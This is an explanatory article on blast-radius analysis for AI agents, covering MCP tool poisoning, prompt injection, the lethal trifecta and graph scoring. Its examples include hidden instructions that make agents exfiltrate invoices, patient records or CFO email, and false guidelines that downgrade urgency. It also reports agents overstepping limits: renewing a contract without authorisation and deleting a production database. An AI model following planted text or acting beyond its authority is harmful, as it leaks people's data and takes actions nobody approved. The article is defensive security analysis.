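# Blast-radius analysis for AI agents: how far one compromised tool or server can reach

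## What an agent is connected to, and what "blast radius" means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, which are programs that search a database, send an email, book a flight or change a record. The tools depend on other components, such as the servers that run them, software packages, data stores and sometimes other agents. Many of these hold credentials, the keys and tokens that let one program act on another system. Blast-radius analysis examines how much harm could follow if an attacker took over one of these components, or if a component held more permission than its task needs.

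The term "blast radius" comes from explosives, and security engineers applied it to stolen passwords and cloud accounts before anyone applied it to agents. For a stolen password, the analysis mostly means listing what the password gives access to. For an agent, the list is longer and less certain, because a component with hardly any permissions of its own can still send text to the model, and the model can call every other component.

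### One request, from the user to a tool and back

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An MCP server is a program that uses this standard to offer tools or data to agents. It can run on the user's machine or on the internet.

Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) explain the arrangement with a flight booking in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. A user asks an assistant for a flight from London to New York next week. The assistant application (the "host") contains the language model and a client, which exchanges messages with servers. The booking server offers tools for searching flights, choosing seats, making reservations and taking payment. It connects to the airline databases and a payment gateway.

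The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) describes the order of events. The client first requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the expected inputs. The host places these definitions in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The model then proposes a call, such as a flight search with two cities and a date. The client sends the call, the server runs the search with whatever credentials it holds for the airline systems, and the result returns through the client to the context. The model then either answers the user or proposes another call.

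By this point the context holds the user's request, descriptions written by whoever maintains the server, and results that may include anything a stranger managed to put in the database. As Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model processes. Most of the problems described below arise because language models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight it deserves.

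Application code can call a known tool without involving the model, and a host can pass data from one server to another without showing the model every intermediate result, a design that AI Engineer describes in its guide for developers. The protocol's July 2026 revision, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on its blog, moved a little in the other direction by putting some bookkeeping into the model's context. It removed the opening handshake and sessions, so each request carries its own details. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, should now give the model an identifier, which the model includes in the next call.

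In this exchange, the client presents a token to the server, and the server holds keys for the systems behind it. Each credential has a scope, the set of actions it permits. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers the theft of a token whose scope includes all files, the whole database and administrator functions, and lists "expanded blast radius" as the first risk. One reason such tokens exist, according to the document, is that when a server doesn't specify the scope it wants, the client requests every scope the server lists, because a general-purpose client can't judge which ones matter. The user and the login service are supposed to narrow the request.

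A server on the user's own machine can be dangerous even without a token, because unless it is sandboxed, it runs with the same privileges as the client. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but a host can conform to the standard without offering that option.

### Flawed, hostile or merely over-privileged

A flaw in a component's software can make that component the starting point of harm. In the shopping basket example, if the server never checks whether a basket belongs to the caller, anyone who obtains or guesses the identifier of another customer's basket can read or change it. The attacker can do only what the flaw allows, which may be much less than everything the server can do.

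A component can also be malicious from the outset, or an attacker can take it over later. Errico and colleagues describe attackers who publish servers in public registries or alter a server after users have come to trust it. When they wrote, a developer could list a server in the official MCP registry by proving ownership of a code repository or web domain, without a code review or malware scan. Remote servers are harder to guard against because their operators can change tool descriptions at will, as Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different*. A server on the user's machine changes only when the user installs an update, which gives someone a chance to inspect it. If a component is hostile, it is prudent to assume that the attacker has all of its credentials.

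A component can also work exactly as designed but be over-privileged, meaning that it holds more permission than the task needs. Errico and colleagues distinguish this kind of harm from a bug, where behaviour contradicts the program's logic, and from a misconfiguration, where operators expose capabilities they never meant to grant. Here the agent issues well-formed calls and follows the available policies, but still chains the calls into a bad result. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security managers, gives an example that involves no attacker. An invoice-processing agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract.

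The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, instead distinguishes traditional threats that agents amplify from new attack routes in its white paper on MCP, and there are established terms for both.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines the old principle of least privilege as giving the running identity only the capabilities its current task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. For example, a flight-search tool that also holds the payment key violates this principle.

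A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. According to Schneider, MCP is prone to this problem because a tool request does not inherently identify the user behind it, so a server with broad authority may act for the wrong person. The protocol's security guidance covers a narrower version at login, in which an attacker exploits a user's earlier consent to gain access in that user's name.

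Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. Willison and others independently coined the term in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes data a visitor entered as a command (Willison, 2026). Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, where the user persuades the model to break its own rules.

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description. The description enters the context before any call, so the planted text can take effect even if the agent never uses the poisoned tool. In both cases the agent has become the confused deputy.

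### Direct reach and reach through the agent

Direct reach is what a compromised component can read or change with its own credentials and network access. An engineer can in principle determine it from the configured keys, scopes and open network routes. Reach through the agent is what the component can read or change by influencing the model to call other tools. This depends on what else the agent is connected to, so a weather server may be harmless alongside a calculator but a serious problem alongside a payroll system.

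In June 2026 Microsoft published a scenario in which nearly all the harm comes through the agent. A finance team builds an agent to help analysts with vendor invoices. The team connects it to a database server that holds the approved vendor list, an email connector, and a third-party "enrichment" server that checks bank details against an outside reference database. The team's service owner approves the third-party server, but nobody does a separate security review.

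Later, a developer pushes an update to that server. The tool's name and the summary users see stay the same, but the description the model reads now contains an instruction, hidden in what looks like formatting guidance, to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and send the summary along with the bank-details check. If a changed description does not trigger a new approval, the new text goes live at once.

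An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices and attaches the summary to its call to the enrichment server. The server returns a plausible "validated" response and also sends the summary to an address the attacker controls. The analyst sees a normal-looking answer, and default configurations may not raise an alert.

Every step was within the rules, since the team had approved the tool, the database query ran with the analyst's own permissions, and the outgoing call went to a server on the allowed list. The enrichment server could directly reach only the bank details that the agent sent it and the reference database. Through the agent, it also reached the invoices, for which it never held a credential. An audit of the server's own permissions would have missed this access, and tightening those permissions would not have prevented it. This is why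 Microsoft argues for supplementing least privilege with "least agency", which limits what an agent may do unattended even when its permissions are already narrow.

Microsoft's scenario shows that a compromised component can have a path to another tool, but not how often an attack would succeed. Microsoft names no affected organisation, and its post is also a guide to its own security products. The post does link the pattern to a technique that the security firm Invariant Labs disclosed in April 2025, and it reports observations of such techniques against enterprise agents in 2026. But the walkthrough assumes that the model follows the planted text. Only experiments can measure the crossing rate, which is the share of attempts in which a compromised component gets the agent to misuse another tool.

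### Where the blast radius ends

Jarmak defines blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision is necessary. An agent's blast radius depends on its effective capabilities, which are its credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens, and any service that will act on its behalf. A warning in the prompt does not reduce these capabilities. Jarmak stresses the indirect routes. An agent that cannot delete a backup may still be able to assume a role that can, edit the policy that forbids it, retrieve a stored administrator's token, or use a helper service to delete it. Her motivating case is a practitioner's report of an agent that deleted a production database with credentials that also gave access to the backups.

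OpenAI's guide separates three concepts. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in force. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision. In the guide's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare a message to an outsider. Requiring a person to approve each message limits the sending, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and the data may still leave by some other permitted path.

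Jarmak's blast radius is therefore closest to OpenAI's maximum completed effect, because both stop at the next decision. OpenAI's effective blast radius measures remaining harm, so it can differ widely between two agents that reach the same number of systems. The larger difficulty is defining a decision. In the invoice scenario, the database checked the analyst's permissions and the query passed. Read literally, Jarmak's definition might end the blast radius at that check, even though the check limited nothing. OpenAI's word "independent" handles the case better, because it requires the decision to come from something that the planted text cannot influence and that can distinguish a question about one supplier from a request for thirty unpaid invoices. A human approver does not automatically qualify either. Jarmak warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains reviewers to approve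 by reflex.

One way to compare components numerically is to weight each resource by the harm that its exposure or misuse would cause. The blast radius of a compromised component is then the sum of the weights of everything it can reach, directly or through the agent. Multiplying that sum by the probability of the compromise gives the expected blast radius. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) sets out this calculation formally for credentials. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) also separates a direct radius from an effective one, but it defines each as a largest distance, not a sum.

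### The lethal trifecta

A much quicker test for data theft is whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the private data and send it out.

The capabilities can be spread across separate tools. In Errico and colleagues' example, the instruction arrives in a customer-support ticket, the data is in a warehouse that the attacker could never open, the exit is an email account or a web address, and the agent connects them. They imagine a product manager who, for convenience, connects an assistant to two issue trackers, email, customer support and the company's data warehouse, and has no reason to think of this as a security decision. A single email tool can also supply the whole trifecta,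 since anyone can write to the inbox, its contents are private, and the tool may also send email. Exits are easy to overlook, because data can also leave through an image loaded from a web address or a link that the user clicks.

A hostile server makes the combination even easier to complete. In Microsoft's scenario, the enrichment server's description contained the untrusted content, and the agent's calls to that server provided a way to send data out. The only other part needed was private data, which the finance team had connected themselves.

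Removing any one part of the trifecta stops the theft, because the theft needs all of them. In graph terms, each part is a cut set, a set of connections or conditions whose removal blocks every path to a given harm. Willison prefers removing a part to using filters that try to recognise malicious text, because a filter that catches 95% of attacks still misses 5%, which a determined attacker can exploit. The exit is usually the easiest part to give up. He points to ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026 and which restricts outgoing network requests by fixed rules, without an AI system judging each case.

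OpenAI acknowledges in its description of Lockdown Mode that injected text can still reach the model and affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft. An attacker who wants to delete a record or plant a false one needs only a way to get text in front of the model and a tool with write permission, not a way to send data out.

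## How reach is calculated on a graph

The trifecta gives a yes-or-no answer for one kind of harm. To compare components or cover other kinds of harm, an engineer can draw the agent's connections as a graph, a set of points (nodes) with arrows (directed edges) between them. A program can then trace where a compromise could spread.

### Nodes, edges and the search

Each component, including the agent itself, is a node. Each asset an attacker might want is also a node, whether it is data, such as unpaid invoices, or an ability, such as sending email from a company address. An arrow from one node to another means that control of the first gives some access to the second. An agent's graph needs four kinds of arrow.

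| Relation | Direction of the arrow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loads | From a software package to the program that loads it | The package's code runs with that program's privileges |
| Holds a credential for | From the holder to the system that the credential opens | Whoever controls the holder can use the credential |
| Can call | From the agent to the tool | Whoever steers the agent can use the tool |
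| Can place text before | From the source of the text to the agent that reads it | The model may follow an instruction in the text |

The arrows point in the direction an attack travels, which is often the reverse of their direction in an ordinary software diagram. For example, a server depends on its packages, but a compromise travels from the package to the server. An agent and a tool usually have two arrows between them, because the agent can call the tool and the tool's results enter the agent's context.

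To find a component's reach, the program starts at its node and marks every node that an arrow leads to. It repeats this from each newly marked node and stops when a round marks no new nodes. The search ends even if the graph contains loops, because the program never needs to mark a node twice.

In Microsoft's invoice agent scenario, a search can start at the third-party enrichment server. One arrow leads from the server to the outside reference database, and another leads to the agent, which reads the server's tool description and results. From the agent, arrows lead to the vendor database and the email connector, and from there to the unpaid invoices, the approved vendor list and whatever the connector can read or send. Without the text arrow from the server to the agent, the search would have returned only the server's direct reach.

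Starting from the email connector or the vendor database also produces the same list of assets, because the agent reads text from all three and can call all three. On a graph drawn this way, every tool of a single agent reaches the same assets, so reach alone cannot rank the tools. A ranking requires either an estimate of how likely each compromise is or a stricter rule about which arrows to draw.

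### From reach to a score

*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* takes the route of estimating likelihoods, for ordinary online services that issue credentials to one another. Its two basic formulas carry over to agents:

BR(x) = Σ w(v), summed over every asset v in Reach(x)

Total = Σ p(x) · BR(x), summed over every component x

Here x is the component whose compromise the engineer is considering, and Reach(x) is the list that the search returns. The harm weight of asset v is w(v), which is zero or higher. The probability that x is compromised within a fixed period, such as the time between changes of its keys, is p(x). The weights and probabilities are inputs, and the paper offers no method for estimating the probabilities.

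An asset counts once for every component that can reach it. Suppose two servers can each reach a payroll file of weight 100, and each has a 10% chance of compromise. Each server contributes 10, so the file adds 20 to the total. Multiplying each asset's weight by the sum of the compromise probabilities of the components that can reach it, then adding the results, gives the same total. The double counting is useful because cutting either server's route to the file lowers the score. The largest reductions come from components that are both easy to compromise and well connected.

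But 20 overstates the expected loss, because an attacker who already has the file gains nothing by reaching it again. The expected loss is 100 times the probability that at least one server is compromised. That is 19 if the compromises are independent and 10 if they always happen together, perhaps because the servers share a login. If each server had a 60% chance of compromise, the file would add 120 to the total, more than its weight of 100. The total is therefore an index for comparing designs, not a forecast of loss. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius* proves that the total is never lower than the exact expected loss, and that the two are close when compromises are independent and unlikely.

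Even comparisons between designs can be wrong, because a design with one server that has a 20% chance of compromise scores the same as the two servers that share a login, although its expected loss is 20 and theirs is 10. The paper recommends rescoring the candidate designs with an explicit model of dependence when the probabilities are large or strongly linked. It also counts a machine with several roles as a single compromise and merges everything the machine reaches before adding up the weights.

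The paper's model is narrower than an agent's graph. It leaves out compromised software packages and any spread that doesn't use a credential. Each service also gets its credentials from exactly one source, so the graph is a tree. The tree's depth affects the score because a compromised service also compromises the services it issues credentials to. In a toy example, having the root issue credentials directly to every service halves the score, from 0.06 to 0.03. An agent's graph has loops and several routes to the same asset. The search and both sums still work on such a graph, but the paper's fast methods for finding the best credential tree do not.

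### Harmless parts and harmful chains

Research on agent skills offers a stricter rule for drawing arrows. Skills are packages of instructions, scripts and data that an agent loads when a task requires them. ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, scans each submission and labels it "clean" if it passes. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looks for clean skills that become dangerous in combination.

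In the researchers' main example, one skill reads an Outlook inbox and another sends email to any address. The user asked the agent to check the inbox and "handle what's needed". The inbox contained a message from the chief financial officer with contract amounts, and a phishing message with instructions to forward the audit material using the second skill. The agent sent the contract amounts and vendor names to the attacker. When the researchers uninstalled the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused.

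To find such pairs automatically, Li and colleagues wrote a program that summarises what each skill takes in, what it puts out and what effects it has. The program draws an arrow from one skill's output to another skill's input only if four conditions hold:

- The data types are compatible.
- The agent can see the output. A scan result that a skill writes only to a private log fails this condition.
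- The agent can supply the input. A skill that needs a login token the agent doesn't have fails this one.
- The skills' own files contain evidence that the agent can see the output and supply the input.

The program then searches for paths from private data or untrusted content to a forbidden effect, such as sending data out without authorisation, running code or writing to the agent's memory. It drops any path that passes through a sanitising step or an explicit authorisation. For each remaining path, it checks whether a simulated marker would still be present at the end, and a language model judges whether a plausible task could link the steps.

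Among 13,598 clean skills, the program found 612 dangerous chains. The researchers attacked every chain on an isolated network, using three agent frameworks with three models each and up to two attempts per combination. On average, 79.2% of the chains worked. The program had already selected these chains, and the agents had the necessary skills installed, so 79.2% is not the share of ordinary agents that an attacker could exploit.

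Whether the individual skills count as harmless depends on the scanner. A second scanner, from Cisco, rated every skill safe in 84 of the 612 chains. It flagged at least one skill in 522 others, and labels were missing or incomplete for the remaining six. The 84 chains are therefore the strongest evidence that a dangerous chain can consist entirely of harmless skills.

The conditions remove many edges. On a subset of 1,062 popular skills, a graph that joined every type-compatible output and input had 1,047,207 edges, while the full method produced 13 candidate chains. All 13 worked on at least one framework with the model GLM-5.1. Removing the condition that the agent can see the output raised the number of candidates to 126, of which 40.0% worked. Removing the condition that the agent can supply the input produced 103 candidates, of which 33.2% worked. Li and colleagues also report a success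 rate of 85.6% for their method, against 16.5% and 18.2% for two simpler ones, but these rates are not directly comparable because the first comes from the full collection and the other two from samples of the popular subset.

For the invoice agent, a rule like this lets an engineer justify deleting arrows. Suppose the host shows the model only a yes or no from the enrichment server, and takes the tool's description from a fixed copy that the team has reviewed. The server can no longer send the model its own text, so the engineer can delete the text arrow. The server can then reach only what its own credentials allow.

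### When agents delegate to other agents

An agent may delegate part of its task to a sub-agent, which may delegate part of that in turn. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes an authorisation system outside the model that prevents the blast radius from growing along such a chain.

Each member of the chain has a scope that lists the resources, types of action and classes of data it may use, along with combinations of actions that are off limits. When one member delegates to another, the system keeps only the permissions that appear both in the delegator's scope and in the delegate's role, and it combines the prohibitions of both. There is also a budget. Every resource r has a value, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and each action uses up part of a ceiling. For a member p of the chain, Muruaga defines the maximal blast radius as the resources that are in scope and still affordable:

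BR_max(p) = all r in the scope of p for which blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − consumed(p)

This is a set of resources, whereas BR(x) is a sum of weights. The set can overstate what an attacker could do in practice. If 0.5 of the budget remains and reaching each of ten databases uses 0.4, the set contains all ten, although the agent has enough budget left to reach only one.

The theorem is that a delegate's set always lies inside its delegator's set. Narrowing the scope can remove resources but can't add any. The budget ceiling can't rise, and whatever the delegator has already consumed also counts against the delegate's budget, so the delegate can't have more budget left than the delegator. Any resource within the delegate's scope and remaining budget is therefore within the delegator's too. The same argument applies at each step of the chain.

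A sub-agent must inherit the budget its delegator has already consumed. If it started with a fresh budget, it could reach a resource that its delegator no longer could, even with a narrower scope. The guarantee also depends on every tool call passing through the system's gateway, and on the attacker being unable to compromise that gateway or forge a signature. The system keeps no record from one session to the next. Muruaga tested 24 attack variants aimed at a prohibited outcome, and the only one that succeeded split its steps across sessions.

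The theorem leaves two further gaps. It compares a delegate only with its own delegator, so it gives no limit for several sub-agents working in parallel, which could use the same remaining budget twice unless the system counts their use against one shared total. The theorem also limits only what a compromised sub-agent does with its own authority. It doesn't cover reach back up the chain through the delegating agent, which has a wider scope and can act on an instruction planted in the sub-agent's reply.

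Muruaga addresses this problem with a system that remembers which types of action an agent has taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair, such as reading a confidential document and then sending something outside. If the list of forbidden pairs includes at least one pair required for each prohibited outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. On InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 attack cases, the rule stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair from the list. In the other 510 cases, where one permitted action is enough to cause the harm, 60.4% of the attacks succeeded despite the rule.

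Another experiment used AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated workplaces. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate call, so the results did not depend on whether the model would resist the attack. Between 75% and 100% of the data thefts succeeded without the system, depending on the workplace, and none succeeded with it. Across all types of attack, 18 of 609 succeeded with the system in place, and 14 of these used the same type of action as the user's own task. The system also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

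### Spread by access and by persuasion

Where many agents work side by side, a compromise can also pass between agents that never delegate to each other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models this with two layers of connections. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and they describe the paper as preliminary.

The technical layer consists of shared credentials, shared tools and open network routes. Each agent has c such connections on average, and a compromise crosses each one with probability q. The persuasion layer records which agents can put text in front of which others. Each agent can address c′ others on average, and each recipient does what the message asks with probability p, an acceptance rate unrelated to the p(x) in the earlier formula. A persuaded agent has no technical fault and acts with its own legitimate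 permissions.

In the early stages of an outbreak, one compromised agent therefore compromises about β = cq + c′p others. If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out. Above 1 it can take off, in which case it reaches a share S of all the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

Suppose a security team measures cq = 0.8 for the technical layer, which is safe by itself. If the persuasion layer adds 0.4, β rises to 1.2 and an outbreak that takes off reaches 31% of the agents. If it adds 0.8, the share is 64%.

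Splitting the agents into groups helps only if the groups are isolated in both layers. With β = 2, an outbreak can reach about 80% of the agents. Dividing them into eight sealed groups cuts that to 10% for an attacker who starts in one group, but an attacker who starts in all eight can still reach the same 80%. If the groups can still message each other freely and c′p alone exceeds 1, technical isolation no longer caps the outbreak.

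Adding the two layers assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the compromise by both routes. If it can pass on only the message, the larger of cq and c′p has to exceed 1, and the agents in the 0.8 and 0.4 example stay safe. Nagaraj and Lee regard the sum as the cautious choice. They also think it is usually realistic in a shared workspace, where the harmful action is often writing something that other agents will read.

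All their numbers are illustrative, and the formula describes a very large population with random connections, unlike a company with twelve agents around one shared server. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) relaxes the assumption that all agents are alike, again with made-up numbers. A compromised agent in a well-connected group compromises, on average, 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. A compromised agent in the isolated group compromises 0.45 others there and 0.55 in the connected group. The compromise would die out in either group alone, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. Together, the groups have a growth factor of 1.092 because the compromise passes from one to the other and back, which a team that tested each group separately would miss.

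The two layers also need different controls. Separating networks and narrowing credentials reduces c and q. Reducing c′ and p requires a company to restrict which agents may message each other and ensure that a message from another agent never carries the user's authority.

### Cut sets

Tracing paths also shows where to block them. A cut set is a set of measures that together block every path, and it is minimal if dropping any one measure leaves a path open. In the invoice example, every path from the enrichment server to the invoices uses both the text arrow into the agent and the arrow from the agent to the vendor database, so removing either arrow is a minimal cut set. Revoking the server's credential for the reference database does not affect those paths. If the engineer weights each arrow by how undesirable its removal would be, standard algorithms can find the cut with the lowest total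 weight between one component and one asset.

Matsuoka applies cut sets to a larger scenario, in which many agents carry a dormant instruction and a later message triggers them to delete data and backups. This disaster requires six conditions, so blocking any one of them prevents it. The instruction must be present, survive until someone needs it, and respond to a trigger. The agent must have the authority to act, the target must fall within that authority, and containment and recovery must fail.

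The attacker also has to reach many agents, which can happen in three ways. A compromised model or skill can carry the instruction into many agents from the start, or someone can plant it later in shared memory. Both routes also need a trigger message that reaches many agents. The third way is for agents to pass the compromise to one another. A defender who can't guarantee any of the six conditions can block both mass trigger messages and agent-to-agent spread. Another minimal cut set is verifying releases, controlling what gets written to shared memory and blocking agent-to-agent spread. Scanning releases alone leaves the shared-memory and agent-to-agent routes open.

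Some cuts are much easier to enforce than others, even though they count equally in the graph. Finding a dormant instruction requires recognising malicious meaning in text or in a model's weights, and detection may be incomplete. A program outside the model can block a deletion without interpreting anything. Matsuoka therefore prefers external limits on authority and backups that the agents can't alter. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets would not count as an external limit, because the attacker may control what the model does with it.

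### Where the graph can mislead

A search can follow only the arrows drawn in the graph. In an example from *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius*, a payments service and an orders service both accept credentials from an issuer in a different trust domain. A graph of credential derivation omits this, so the two services wrongly look safe from a compromise of that issuer. Li and colleagues leave out channels that bypass the agent's reasoning, such as shared files and environment variables. They make no claim about how many dangerous chains they missed, since nobody knows how many exist. A short list of reachable assets is weaker evidence than a long one, because a missing arrow makes a dangerous component look safe, whereas an extra arrow wastes an engineer's time.

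Unlike a valid credential, which opens its system every time, a text arrow works only when the model follows the planted instruction, and it does so on only some attempts. Treating every text arrow as certain gives a worst case, which is useful for deciding what to rule out but poor for ranking. The alternative is to multiply each asset's weight by the measured crossing rate, the share of attempts in which the instruction succeeds.

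However, a crossing rate measured for one combination of model and host may not hold for another. When Li and colleagues ran the same 612 chains with GPT-5.5, 96.9% worked in the OpenCode framework and 51.1% in OpenClaw. They attribute OpenClaw's lower overall rate to a gateway that checks some calls. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 68.0% worked in OpenCode and 92.3% in OpenClaw, so the gateway can't be the whole explanation.

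An engineer can't safely multiply the success rates of the steps along a path. If an instruction has a 50% chance of passing each of two steps, its chance of passing both is 25% only if the steps are independent. When the same model makes both decisions, wording that worked once may well work again. According to Matsuoka, separate demonstrations of every step show that each part of an attack is feasible, but not that anyone has completed the whole path or that the odds stay the same once the steps are combined.

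The weights are matters of judgement. Giving a payroll file 100 and a customer list 50 implies that two leaked customer lists are as bad as one leaked payroll file, and few organisations have agreed on such a rate. Nagaraj and Lee set no such rate and keep each type of harm on its own scale. For irreversible harm, they set a maximum acceptable probability, because no later control can make up for it. This avoids false precision, but an engineer deciding which of two components to fix first may get a different answer on each scale.

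A partial remedy is to change the inputs and see whether the decision changes. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius* did this with a test system of 32 services, tripling the probability of compromise in the largest cluster, up to a cap of 25%. The best design still had six trust domains. This offers limited reassurance, because six was the largest number tested and the starting probabilities were synthetic. But the procedure takes little effort and works just as well for weights. If a component stays at the top of the list under every set of weights that colleagues are prepared to defend, they can fix it without first agreeing on which set is right.

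## A patient-triage agent worked through

Suppose a hospital's website lets patients describe their symptoms to an agent. The agent assigns an urgency level, books an appointment to match and notifies the patient. The hospital, the agent and all the numbers in this example are fictional.

### Four servers and five assets

The agent uses four servers. An outside company runs the guideline server, which takes a list of symptoms and returns advice on how urgently the patient needs care. The hospital runs the other three. The records server holds one token that can read and write every patient's record, although the agent deals with one patient at a time. The scheduling server can create, move and cancel appointments. The messaging server can send texts and emails in the hospital's name.

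The hospital gives each asset a harm weight:

| Asset | Harm weight | Server with a credential for it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing records | 10 | Records |
| Reading records | 8 | Records |
| Urgency level | 6 | None |
| Outbound messages | 5 | Messaging |
| Appointments | 4 | Scheduling |
| Total | 33 | |

No server holds the urgency level, because the model works it out from the symptoms, the patient's record and the guideline.

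The hospital also estimates the probability that an attacker will compromise each server within a year. Its estimates are 0.10 for the guideline server, 0.01 for records, and 0.03 each for scheduling and messaging.

### Where such numbers might come from

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) rates the impact of attacks on a healthcare assistant from 1 to 5, and this scale is one starting point for the weights. A 1 means no clinical harm, and a 2 means minor, easily recoverable effects on a few non-critical patients. A 3 means recoverable harm to one patient, a 4 means serious harm to one patient or moderate harm to many, and a 5 means life-threatening harm or a system-wide failure.

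Doubling those scores gives weights out of ten. Write access to every record would score 5, because someone who altered allergies and medication lists across a hospital could kill patients. Misplaced appointments might score 2. Urgency has a weight of 6, so its score is 3, which assumes that staff usually notice a wrong urgency level before it causes lasting damage. False messages score between 2 and 3, since most patients would ring to check but some would stay at home.

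The scale doesn't work for leaked records, because it measures clinical harm and a leak may cause none. The 8 for reading records is a judgement about privacy, which the hospital's privacy officer would have to defend separately.

Probabilities are harder to find. Nagaraja and Bahsi also grade likelihood from 1 to 5, by how much technical skill and knowledge of clinical routines an attack requires. Those grades can help rank the servers, but a 4 doesn't mean an 80% chance. For actual percentages, the hospital would have to guess from its own incident history and its suppliers'.

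There are reasons to guess higher for the outside guideline server than for the hospital's own. The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a coalition of private US health organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. According to its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), many healthcare organisations have incomplete or outdated lists of their vendors, and vendors leave some AI-specific security risks unreported. This supports that ranking, but it can't settle whether the figure should be 10% or 5%.

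### Counting only each server's own access

With its own credentials, a compromised records server reaches 8 + 10 = 18. Scheduling reaches 4, messaging reaches 5, and the guideline server reaches nothing on the list. Multiplying by the probabilities gives expected blast radii of 0.18 for records, 0.15 for messaging, 0.12 for scheduling and 0 for guidelines, a total of 0.45.

A hospital that audited only credentials would therefore check the records server first and the guideline server last. It would also assign no risk to the urgency level, because no server has a credential for it, even though a wrong urgency level is the most obvious way for a triage agent to hurt someone.

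### Adding reach through the agent

Now assume that any compromised server can steer the agent to every tool. Each server then reaches all five assets, with a combined weight of 33.

| Server | Probability | Direct reach | Expected, direct only | Reach including the agent | Expected, including the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 (last) | 33 | 3.30 (first) |
| Records | 0.01 | 18 | 0.18 (first) | 33 | 0.33 (last) |
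| Scheduling | 0.03 | 4 | 0.12 (third) | 33 | 0.99 (joint second) |
| Messaging | 0.03 | 5 | 0.15 (second) | 33 | 0.99 (joint second) |
| Total | 0.17 | | 0.45 | | 5.61 |

The guideline server moves from last to first and accounts for 59% of the new total, which is more than 12 times the old total. The records server moves from first to last, although its figure rises from 0.18 to 0.33. Every server now reaches the same assets, so their order depends only on their probabilities.

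The records are in more danger than before. Reading and writing them have a combined weight of 18, and the four probabilities add up to 0.17, so the records contribute 18 × 0.17 = 3.06 to the total of 5.61. Only 0.18 of that comes from a compromise of the records server, and the other 2.88 comes from compromises of servers that never held a credential for a patient's record.

The total slightly exceeds the expected loss because of the double counting. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 16.2% and the expected loss is about 5.33. The assumption that steering always succeeds matters much more. If the model ignored some of the planted instructions, the loss that the agent adds on top of the 0.45 would be smaller.

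### Two routes from the guideline server

An attacker who takes over the guideline server can use the agent to leak patient records. When a patient reports a rash, the agent queries the guideline server about how urgent rashes are. The response includes text that the model treats as an instruction to collect other patients' records. The agent requests them from the records server, which returns them because the token gives access to every patient's records. The agent then sends them to an outside address through the messaging server.

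Restricting the messaging server to patients' verified phone numbers would stop the agent from messaging records to any other number. But the agent could still include the records in its next question to the guideline server, much as the invoice agent in Microsoft's scenario attached its summary to a bank-details check. A reliable safeguard has to act earlier, either where the guideline text enters the model's context or where the agent gains access to other patients' records.

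A patient describes the early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The compromised server returns a guideline that classifies those signs as routine. The agent therefore assigns too low an urgency level, books an appointment for the following week and sends the patient a confirmation.

This route needs no hidden instruction. The agent makes the same calls in the same order as for any patient, and the false guideline looks like an ordinary one. A filter that searches for planted commands would find none, and a model trained to ignore commands in tool results would still follow the false guideline, because its job is to use the guideline it receives. The hospital could catch the change by comparing the returned guideline with a trusted copy or by having a clinician check the triage level.

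### Attack trees start from the harm

Unlike the graph search, an attack tree starts from a harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Nagaraja and Bahsi, computer scientists at Northern Arizona University, applied attack trees to healthcare in two papers of March 2026. Both analyse a model system rather than a real deployment. The system has a web application, a store of patient records, an agent that coordinates the work, a language model, and outside services such as translators and clinical knowledge bases.

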